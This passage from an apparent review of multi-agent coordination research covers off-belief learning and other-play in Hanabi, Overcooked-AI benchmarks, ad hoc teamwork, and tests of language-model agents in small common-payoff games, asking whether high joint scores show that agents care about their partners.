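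Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Independent designers should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from errors in training. In Hanabi, the basic version of off-belief learning averaged 20.92 points with itself and 20.85 with independently trained copies. Pairs can get most of the available points without conventions.

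Designers can also repeat the process. A level 2 agent assumes that a level 1 agent produced the past actions, a level 3 agent assumes a level 2 agent did, and so on. Each level can infer a little more from a hint, but all designers build up these inferences in the same order. Level 4 agents scored an average of 24.10 when paired with themselves and 23.76 with independently trained copies. With a bot that imitated human play, they averaged 16.76, compared with 8.55 for other-play agents. These averages come from five training runs per method and 5,000 games per agent.

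The players have the same reward at every level of off-belief learning. The method changes an agent's beliefs about why its partner acted, but not the agent's goal.

### A flaw in the argument for other-play

Hu and colleagues claim that other-play is the best arrangement between designers, but this assumes that the other-play objective has a single best policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this assumption can be false.

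Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Under other-play the two policies are equally good, with an expected total of 0.5. But if one designer's agent repeats and the other's switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the expected total falls to −0.5.

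Treutlein and colleagues fixed other-play by adding a rule that ranks tied policies, so that all designers choose the same one. They proved that the fixed version is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. In tests on two small games, it came close to the best possible score. But the ranking can be arbitrary, and agreeing on it in advance is the kind of prior arrangement that zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

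As in the original lever game, care would not help, because it would not tell either agent whether to repeat or switch.

Differences in implementation may matter less in practice than feared. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, a newer cooperative game, and kept the 11 that played well enough with their own training partners. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. But one team wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game, so teams working separately might still produce less compatible agents.

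### Testing with human-like partners

Tests with real people are slow and hard to repeat. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built "human proxies", programs that stand in for human players. They trained the programs to imitate human moves from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting too far from human play. They keep the proxies on their own server and allow each entrant 1,000 games with them. Entrants may train on 3,079 of the human games, and the rest remain private.

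The initial two-player results included the following.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training with a program that imitates people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitating people only | 2.12 | 0 |

The proxies themselves averaged 22.76. Other-play's mean is well below its median, which suggests that it often played well but lost all its lives in many other games. In a smaller test of 100 games, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91, even though its prompt described the human conventions.

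The agent trained with off-belief learning worked best with human-like partners, even though its training used no human games. It had therefore learned nothing about people in particular, let alone what is good for them. It succeeded by interpreting hints cautiously and giving hints that others could interpret.

These results depend on how closely the proxies resemble people. The two-player proxies predicted 63 percent of human moves in games they had not been trained on, and they gave hints about as often as people did. But Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them in live games with people. All the human games in the data came from players who follow one published family of conventions, so a high score may not carry over to beginners or people who play differently.

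Recent measurements also suggest that off-belief agents reach high scores in a somewhat different way from people. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared human games with five levels of off-belief agents. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points and the human games averaged 18.52, but people relied more on meanings beyond the literal content of hints. The difference was greatest for hints that point to one card but signal that a player should play another, as Ann's hint does for Ben in the finesse. None of the agents learned to use such hints as people do.

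### Is allowing for a partner's point of view considerate?

Someone might object that these agents already show a kind of care. A good Hanabi player remembers what the partner cannot see, gives hints the partner can use, and avoids codes the partner never learned. People call a native speaker considerate for slowing down for a foreigner, and other-play seems to teach agents something similar.

But a confidence trickster also keeps track of what other people understand. Bard and colleagues note that agents can use predictions about others to exploit them or to coordinate with them. They also point out that a strong poker program, which tries to win the other players' money, reasons about those players' beliefs in ways similar to a strong Hanabi agent.

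Even in Hanabi, taking a partner's point of view does not always mean helping that partner in the ordinary sense. In the finesse, Ann deliberately gives Carl a false belief about his card. She does this to help the team, and Ben corrects the belief, but she needs the same understanding of Carl's mind that she would need to cheat him.

The trained agents may not take anyone's point of view. Other-play trains an agent with randomly relabelled partners and keeps whatever behaviour earns the most points. The agent could learn habits that suit strangers without any model of what a stranger knows. A level 1 off-belief agent plans its hints around what its partner will learn from them, but it interprets every hint it receives as though the partner had chosen it at random, which does not seem considerate.

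The objection is right that this ability can help a partner a great deal. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played with one of three hand-written agents. When the agent did not reason about intentions, 34.4 percent of the cards people played failed, compared with 14.4 percent for one of the two agents that did, even though the cards were about equally risky based on the literal information. But the players share their lives and points in these games, so an agent that prevents its partner's mistake also benefits itself.

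In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outscored people with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience when each played with a varied group of strangers. The experts seemed to do better than the agents only when they played with other experts, although there were few games of each kind. The experts were used to partners who knew their conventions, and the beginners among the strangers did not know them. This is a more plausible explanation for the experts' lower scores than that they cared less about the beginners than the agents did.

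## Overcooked-AI: what a high score with a new partner shows

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen based on a commercial video game. Both cooks see the whole room and neither has to send a message, whereas Hanabi players depend on hints because they cannot see their own cards. Agents trained in self-play still often do badly in the kitchen with unfamiliar partners, which has made it a popular test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination.

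### The kitchen and its five layouts

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each player gets 20 points for every soup. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it, such as a pot or a counter.

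The five original layouts pose different problems:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to some jobs than to others, so the pair does best if each plays to its strengths.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the cooks block each other if they go round it in opposite directions.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
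- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle. Each cook can carry onions around it, but passing them across is faster.

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work worse here than in competitive games such as Go. An agent trained against itself learns to expect a strong opponent, and gains if the real opponent blunders. In one of their examples, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. When the players share a reward, a mistake hurts both. In the matching example, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1, because it chose a plan that only a perfect partner could complete.

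### Practising with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI, with 12 to 17 usable games per layout. They divided the games into two sets and trained a program to imitate the players in each. One imitator served as a practice partner for new agents, and the other stood in for a person during testing. Agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. With the stand-in, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people, while the agent that had practised with the first imitator did much better.

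The experiment with real people gave a similar but weaker result. Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent trained in a small population of other programs (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had discarded 41 games before this analysis, and when those games were included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

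Some of the discarded games had technical faults. In many others, people hardly tried to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. These players received the same points as the agent but seem to have wanted something else. An agent that cared about them might have played along, which would have lowered its score.

Carroll and colleagues also describe how the agents behaved, though they call their explanations speculative. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow a person's choice of route when it carried onions. When it carried a plate to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone stood in the way. The agent had learned both the behavior that looks considerate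 and the one that looks rude because they led to more soup.

The score is also shared, so it doesn't show how much each partner contributed. In most layouts, agents trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to cook well and relied on the model to earn the points. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting with self-play and gradually introducing the human model.

### Practising with many partners

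Human games are expensive to collect, and an agent that has practised with one imitator may adapt too closely to it. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play, which needs no human data. A developer first trains several agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so they may pick up different habits. The developer saves copies of each agent early, midway and at the end of training. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from this pool, whose policies no longer change. The early copies play badly, so the new agent also learns to get soup served with a weak partner.

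Later methods build the pool differently. Maximum entropy population training (MEP) rewards variety within the pool. HSP gives some partners hidden preferences to imitate people's quirks. COLE keeps updating the pool during training.

Fictitious co-play trains a policy π to maximise the average of J(π, πₚ) over the partners πₚ in the pool, in the notation used for other-play. These partners have different policies, whereas other-play only relabels a single policy. The reward is still shared, so an agent that learns to work patiently with a beginner has learned that patience earns points with beginners.

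### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. People and models that imitate them behave erratically, so an agent that practises with them sees more of the situations that can arise in the kitchen. This variety alone might help it do better with strangers, even if it learned nothing specific to people. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

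Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play with added starting states. To collect these states, they had every agent in the second group play with every other and saved every tenth moment of play. Each agent then resumed training with itself, starting each game from one of the saved moments, which might have onions on the wrong counter or a cook in an unusual place. They repeated this cycle ten times. Both groups received the same total amount of training, and no agent trained with another.

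The average scores over 500 games per pairing were as follows. The gap is the difference between self-play and cross-play, before rounding.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
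| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In two of the five layouts, ordinary self-play agents worked almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with themselves. In the other three, adding starting states greatly raised cross-play scores and eliminated complete failures.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original failures came from unfamiliar states. They had watched earlier agents stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion after a person placed plates on several counters, although the agents still had everything they needed to make soup. If an agent fails because its partner has left a plate where it has never seen one, practice starting from such positions should help. Further practice alone should not help much when two agents' conventions clash, because each will keep its own.

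Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variant of the pet-guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the pet. He can always be right, whichever button Alice presses, so the two need no convention. Yet when the researchers mixed ten pairs trained in self-play, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner. A low cross-play score alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the agents have incompatible codes or have never seen a particular bulb.

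The evidence for the kitchen is strong but incomplete. Even with added states, the gap was about a quarter of the self-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so Gessler and colleagues go too far in saying that they nearly closed it in every layout. Clashing conventions may explain some of the remaining gap. The added states also came from games among the same ten agents that later played one another. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its test partners tended to create, and might do worse with people or with agents from another laboratory.

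### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues then designed OvercookedV2 so that broad practice would not be enough. Cooks see only their immediate surroundings, starting positions can vary, and there are several recipes. A sign shows which recipe to cook, but only one cook can see it. The cooks earn 20 points for a correct dish and can lose 20 for a wrong one.

They built three kinds of layout. In the first, the cook who sees the sign can press a button to show the other cook the recipe, but pressing it reduces the score. The second has no button, but the cooks learn whether each dish was right and can use this feedback to work out a code during the game. In the third, the second cook can learn the recipe only by watching which ingredients the first puts in the pot. The table gives average cross-play scores in the simpler version of each layout, with self-play scores in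 brackets.

| Training method | Button | Feedback | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 (154) | −81 (145) | 36 (172) |
| Added starting states | −17 (156) | −55 (161) | 112 (170) |
| Other-play | 4 (122) | −3 (121) | 47 (149) |
| Fictitious co-play | 46 (64) | 6 (35) | 1 (22) |

Agents trained in self-play had invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to new partners. When paired with new partners, some agents stopped working and others kept serving the wrong dish. Broader practice helped little in the feedback layout but tripled the score in the watching layout, so unfamiliar states still caused part of the difficulty there. Agents trained with fictitious co-play had only a small gap between their scores with themselves and with new partners, mainly because they scored poorly even with themselves. Gessler and colleagues used a small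 pool of partners and suggest that a larger one might do better.

Pressing the button takes points from both cooks, and the right dish earns points for both, so a cook who presses it for a partner who cannot see the sign is not making a sacrifice for that partner.

### Choosing the partners and the standard

A cross-play score also depends on who the partners are. If a tester makes the test partners the same way as the training partners, the agent may already have practised with very similar partners. *ZSC-Eval* offers a way to avoid this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start by giving many candidate partners extra rewards or penalties for particular kitchen events, such as a bonus for plating soup. Each candidate also keeps the ordinary reward for soup, so it has no reason to sabotage the game. Alongside each candidate, they train a second agent, called the candidate's best response,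 to earn as much of the ordinary reward as possible with that partner.

They then choose a set of partners so that the best responses to them differ as much as possible. If two partners behave differently but the best response to both is the same, testing with both reveals little more than testing with one. They also include less trained versions of these partners.

Finally, they divide the tested agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

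closeness to best response = J(agent, partner) ÷ J(best response, partner)

Suppose an agent earns 54 points with a slow partner and 120 with a fast one, while the best responses to those partners earn 60 and 200. The agent's closeness, its score divided by the best response's, is 0.9 with the slow partner and 0.6 with the fast one. On points alone, it would seem to work better with the fast partner. Wang and colleagues average the middle half of such ratios. On this measure, all the methods they tested did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones.

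The researchers checked their evaluation method by comparing its ranking of five training methods with the ranking from games with people. In Counter Circuit the two rankings were identical, a correlation of 1.00. The correlation was 0.60 when the test used partners that imitated people, and 0.10 when it used partners trained in self-play. In Coordination Ring the correlations were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70, in the same order. With five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1, so the Counter Circuit result is encouraging but based on few comparisons.

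This design also affects what a high score can show about care. A partner that earns a bonus for plating soup has an interest that the tested agent does not share. The agent could leave the plating to that partner even when doing it itself would be quicker. But the closeness measure counts only the ordinary reward, so this kindness would lower the agent's score. An agent with a care weight of zero therefore has the most reason to aim for a perfect score.

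### Counting what passes between the cooks

A pair of cooks can also reach a high score without doing much together. In Counter Circuit, each can fetch onions, fill a pot and serve soup while ignoring the other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the players' actions depend on each other.

Biswas and colleagues describe each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For example, a cook can pick up an onion from a counter only if an onion is there. If the other cook put it there, the two actions form an interdependent pair. They call the pair constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup that someone serves, and doesn't merely go back and forth. An onion that returns unchanged to the cook who gave it does not count.

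They applied the measure to four methods that train with a pool of partners. They used two layouts, Counter Circuit, where passing things is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is necessary. After a pilot with five people, they ran the main study with 31 students. In the table, "offers ignored" is the share of occasions when a person put down something the agent could have used and the agent did not use it.

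| Method | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, teammates passed little to each other, even in the highest-scoring teams. The best teams with a COLE agent earned 120 points, or six soups, with fewer than four constructive pairs. When COLE and HSP each played with a copy of itself, both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive pairs and HSP had 1.8. Across the human teams, the correlation between points and constructive pairs was 0.19 in Counter Circuit and 0.81 in Forced Coordination.

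The higher correlation is less informative than it seems, because the Forced Coordination layout almost guarantees that points and constructive pairs rise together. The averages for all four methods come to about four constructive pairs per soup, as expected if three onions and a plate have to pass from one cook to the other.

A low count in Counter Circuit doesn't prove bad coordination either. Two cooks who divide the kitchen and keep out of each other's way are coordinating, but the measure doesn't count this. And someone who puts an onion on a counter may just want their hands free. Biswas and colleagues got better evidence that the agents were failing to respond by pairing them with a program whose fixed routine was to pass onions across the counter. COLE agents ignored 89 percent of its offers and MEP agents 76 percent. HSP and fictitious co-play agents ignored all of them and scored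 nothing.

Despite the paper's title, the measure doesn't show why one cook helps another. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus to the training reward for each constructive pair. The agents formed more such pairs, while their soup scores stayed about the same. They learned to use what their partners offered without needing to care about them.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

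In most of these experiments, the agent plays with an unfamiliar partner in a kitchen where it has trained for millions of steps. Zhang and colleagues changed both the partner and the kitchen. They trained a pool of partners in self-play across many different computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool, also in varied kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next step, which depends partly on what the partner does.

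Seventy-three people recruited online played with this agent and with agents from five other methods, for 200 steps each, in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than every other agent in both layouts, and people rated it as more adaptable. It had never trained in either layout, while four of the five other methods had trained in the layout they were tested in.

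More varied partners probably do not explain this advantage. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the new method's pool averaged 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the pool of CoMeDi, a rival method. The varied kitchens probably mattered a good deal, since they force an agent to learn to cook in any kitchen. The prediction task also improved scores between agents.

Agents trained in varied surroundings still need conventions compatible with their partners'. Zhang and colleagues also used a simpler game in which two agents earn a reward by going to the same one of two places. Agents trained in self-play with many arrangements of the places did well with new arrangements but worse with new partners. When both the arrangement and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with a pool of partners.

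The new agent also adjusts to its partner's ability. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it usually puts its onion in the nearest pot if the partner is well trained, apparently because such a partner is likely to help fill it. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to take the onion to a pot that needs only one more, so that at least one soup gets made. This might look like consideration for a beginner, but a selfish player who wanted the points would do the same.

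### What goes into a score

A high score with a new partner may mean that the agent cooks well by itself, handles unfamiliar situations, or fits its actions to its partner's. It may also mean that the partner adjusted to the agent. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn where a self-play agent would walk regardless of them, and keep out of its way. So even the claim that a high score shows coordination skill needs qualifying, and the other explanations do not require the agent to care about its partner.

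A pair's score would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a cook working alone. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person could earn roughly 180 points in Counter Circuit in about 1,200 steps, or 60 points in a 400-step game. A pair that earns 60 may therefore have done no better than one cook with an idle companion. If one cook's best response to the other would bring the pair's total to 160, a pair that earns 110 has achieved half the possible gain from working together. That comparison still would not show which cook had adapted to the other.

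Forced Coordination avoids part of this problem because a cook working alone cannot score, so every soup shows that both cooks contributed. But Wang and colleagues found that this layout hardly separates good training methods from bad ones, since even self-play agents did well with their test partners. Gessler and colleagues did see self-play agents fail there, but adding starting states to the training prevented almost all of those failures, even though the agents still practised only with themselves.

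## Ad hoc teamwork, from robot soccer to language-model agents

A kitchen score measures how well the pair does together, so it cannot show which cook adapted to the other. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues proposed getting around this problem by changing one member and keeping the rest of the team fixed. They challenged other researchers to build an agent that works efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks that every member can contribute to.

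Stone and colleagues open with a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help the cyclist, but they don't know who has a phone or first aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. Stone and colleagues describe the helpers' goals as perfectly aligned, because everyone wants only to help the victim. They therefore take the helpers' concern for granted and ask whether the helpers can sort out who does what. A helper who had come only in the hope of a reward would face the same problem.

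### Swapping one member of a team

To compare two agents, a tester repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a task at random, such as a soccer match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team from a pool of possible teammates, accepting only teams that can reach a minimum expected score.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.

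The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for those tasks and that pool, but a different pool can reverse the ranking. Suppose two robots each fill the gap in three soccer teams. The teams score 2, 1 and 3 goals with the first robot and 4, 0 and 0 with the second, so the first robot wins 6 to 4. If all three teams had been like the first team, the second robot would have won 12 to 6.

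Stone and colleagues had in mind games like pick-up soccer, where people join strangers and quickly find a useful position. RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, later added a similar drop-in challenge. A good drop-in robot should go in goal if nobody else has, and go for the ball more often if its teammates are weak.

The procedure gives much better evidence about one agent's contribution than a single pair's score. But the tester records only one score for the whole team, so an agent that wants its teammates to do well and one that only wants the team to win are both trying to raise the same score.

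### Inferring a teammate's type

An agent that knows how its teammate behaves can work out its best response. With a stranger, it first has to estimate the teammate's type, usually by applying Bayes' rule to a list of possible types.

Suppose a robot's teammate has the ball. The robot's list has two types: a passer, who passes to an open player 80 percent of the time, and a dribbler, who does so 20 percent of the time. The robot starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. If the teammate passes, the probability that it is a passer becomes

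(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The robot must now choose between running forward to receive the next pass and staying back to cover. The table gives invented figures for the team's chance of scoring.

| Robot's action | With a passer | With a dribbler | Expected, before the pass | Expected, after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run forward | 20% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Stay back | 10% | 14% | 12% | 10.8% |

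The robot does better to stay back until it sees its teammate pass. After one pass, it moves forward, which also suits a teammate that passes. Because the two share the same chance of scoring, giving weight to the teammate's interests would not change the robot's choice.

The method works only as well as its list of types, and it can be slow to correct itself. After ten dribbles in a row, the robot would put the chance that its teammate was a passer at about one in a million. If the teammate then switched to passing, the robot would need to see ten passes before it rated the two types equally likely again. Mirsky and colleagues describe a remedy in which the agent's beliefs drift back towards their starting values over time.

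### When the best response looks generous

Sometimes an agent's best response to its partner is to teach it. Stone and colleagues describe a problem in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three levers. The teacher knows each lever's average payoff and can pull any of them. The learner can pull only the two with the lower averages, and repeats whichever has given the best results so far. Both see every result, and the teacher aims to maximise their combined payoff.

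Suppose the teacher and the learner each have one pull left. The teacher's best lever pays 7. One of the learner's levers pays 0 or 12 with equal probability, and the other always pays 2. The learner has seen the first pay 0 and the second pay 2, so it plans to pull the second. If the teacher pulls its best lever, the total is 7 + 2 = 9. If the teacher pulls the uncertain lever instead, its expected payoff is only 6, but half the time the lever pays 12 and the learner switches to it. That raises the learner's expected payoff from 2 to 4, and the expected total to 10.

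The teacher has given up 1 point so that the learner can gain 2. An agent with no interest in the learner would make the same seemingly generous choice, because the teacher's goal counts both payoffs. If each agent kept only what it pulled, the loss would be the teacher's own, and it would make this choice only with a care weight above 0.5. Both versions use the same levers and require the same skill, but only the second can provide evidence about care.

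### What teammates may want for themselves

Whether ad hoc teamwork can reveal a player's motives therefore depends on what players may want for themselves. As the first section noted, Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have private goals but are inconsistent about how far these may conflict with the common task. In their soccer example, they take the stricter view that everyone always pursues the common objective. A player who dribbles when a pass looks better may seem selfish, but they assume the player has seen a chance to score.

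Some of the tests in the survey have unequal rewards. In level-based foraging, agents with different levels of skill gather food, and an agent's reward depends on how much it contributes. Suppose an agent can collect a small item alone for 3 points, or help a weaker teammate with a larger item that brings the agent 2.5 and the teammate 1.5. The agent will help only if its care weight, the value it places on a teammate's point relative to its own, is above one third, so the choice looks like a usable test of motive.

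But Mirsky and colleagues describe the agent's task as choosing actions that maximise the team's return. An agent trained on the team's total would choose the larger item because 4 is more than 3, so its help would reflect the reward its designer had chosen. To learn more, a tester would have to record each player's payoff separately and know which payoff the agent had learned to pursue. Private bonuses for the teammates are not enough, because the agent can make a sacrifice only if it has a payoff of its own to lose.

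### Language models in nine small games

Language-model agents instead get the rules of these games from a written description, with no practice, and can draw on what they learned from their training text. This might make coordination easier, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same material.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested this in nine small common-payoff games. In one, two agents have to pass each other in a tunnel with room for only one at its narrowest point. In another, they have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The study used "text agents", which choose one move at a time, and "code agents", which write a program for both players in advance. The prompts told the agents that they would meet independently developed partners and should aim for high joint scores.

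The researchers looked most closely at Cat and Dog, a pet-guessing game from work on off-belief learning. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the pet from Bob, or signal with a light without losing points. Bob then guesses the pet or declines to guess. If he guesses, they share a gain of 10 points for a right answer or a loss of 10 for a wrong one.

Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If Alice uses the light and Bob acts on it, they score 10 if they share a code and −10 if they have opposite codes. If q is the probability that they share a code, the expected score is 20q − 10, which exceeds 5 only when q is above 0.75, and caring more about Bob would not change that threshold. A stranger has no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so q should be about 0.5 and Alice should remove the wall.

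Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It still used the light, choosing "on means cat", because removing the wall would lose 5 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention and guessed dog without considering the option of not guessing.

Other models had no code. When the researchers gave each model the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only a signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has roughly 70 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as Qwen3-14B and did worse. But small size is not a reliable advantage,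 since Ministral-14B is about the same size as Qwen3-14B and also did worse.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, apparently because it became more likely to reason as if a shared code existed. Three newer models improved with effort, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often each model removed the wall.

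| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The researchers also told models that their partner was an identical copy, so a model with a stable idea of the natural code could use it safely and earn 10. With this information, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. It behaved as though it shared a convention with its copy, although it had none.

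Code agents made the same mistake more systematically. Their programs averaged 9.75 in Cat and Dog when one program controlled both players, and −0.51 when paired with a program from a different model. Many relied on alphabetical order, but some matched "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

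Shared meanings could help, however. In the game Hint-Guess, one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Text agents did about as well as people and usually chose the hints that people would choose, including some that worked by elimination. The agents succeeded when the game's words and features pointed to one sensible reading, but often failed when they had to recognise that there was none.

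### A shared written rule

The researchers then added the same short rule, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to every agent's prompt. It tells the agent to avoid any signal that could just as well have another meaning, and any division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. Like other-play, it is something independent developers could agree on without knowing which game their agents will face.

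The table shows its effect on two text agents in four of the games. Each model played with a copy of itself. A game counts as a failure if it ends at or below a set score, such as 0 in Cat and Dog.

| Game | Model | Score without rule | Score with rule | Failures without rule | Failures with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
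| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 | 8.22 | 23% | 5% |
| Tiny Hanabi | GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 10% | 18% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

The rule solved Cat and Dog, including when different models played together. In a test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the rule, and every pairing scored exactly 5 with it. Each pairing played only five games, but the lack of variation makes the result convincing. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games did not work nearly as well.

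Elsewhere the rule could do harm. Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog in which players can learn a code from early results and use it later. With the rule, both models kept paying to reveal the answer and missed the extra points a code would have brought. On the bridge, Grok's score improved because the bridge collapsed less often, but Grok's failures doubled because each copy waited for the other to step on first.

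The researchers had based the tunnel game on a similar standoff between two Waymo driverless cars that met at a narrow passage, where each tried to let the other through. Giving way is normally considerate, but here it kept both cars from moving.

An automated search found a shorter rule, which is to prefer actions that still make sense under several plausible interpretations. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten rule did. Code agents gained less. The handwritten rule raised their score with other models' programs in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46, but it clearly helped in only one other game.

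### Hanabi and mazes

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models on the full game of Hanabi. Each model played ten games at each team size, from two to five players. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 of the 25 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models that reason at length before answering usually scored above 13, and the others below 10. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points, so these scores are higher than they would be under the published rules.

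In most of the games, every player was a copy of the same model. To test cross-play, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, an OpenAI model. In this setting, the models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, and in five-player games a single Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

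This differs sharply from the Hanabi agents trained in self-play, whose scores collapsed with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues say that language models' cross-play scores "reliably" fall between the two self-play scores, but elsewhere they call the evidence preliminary, which is more accurate because they tested only one pair of models. Both models also received the same detailed instructions, which independently developed agents might not.

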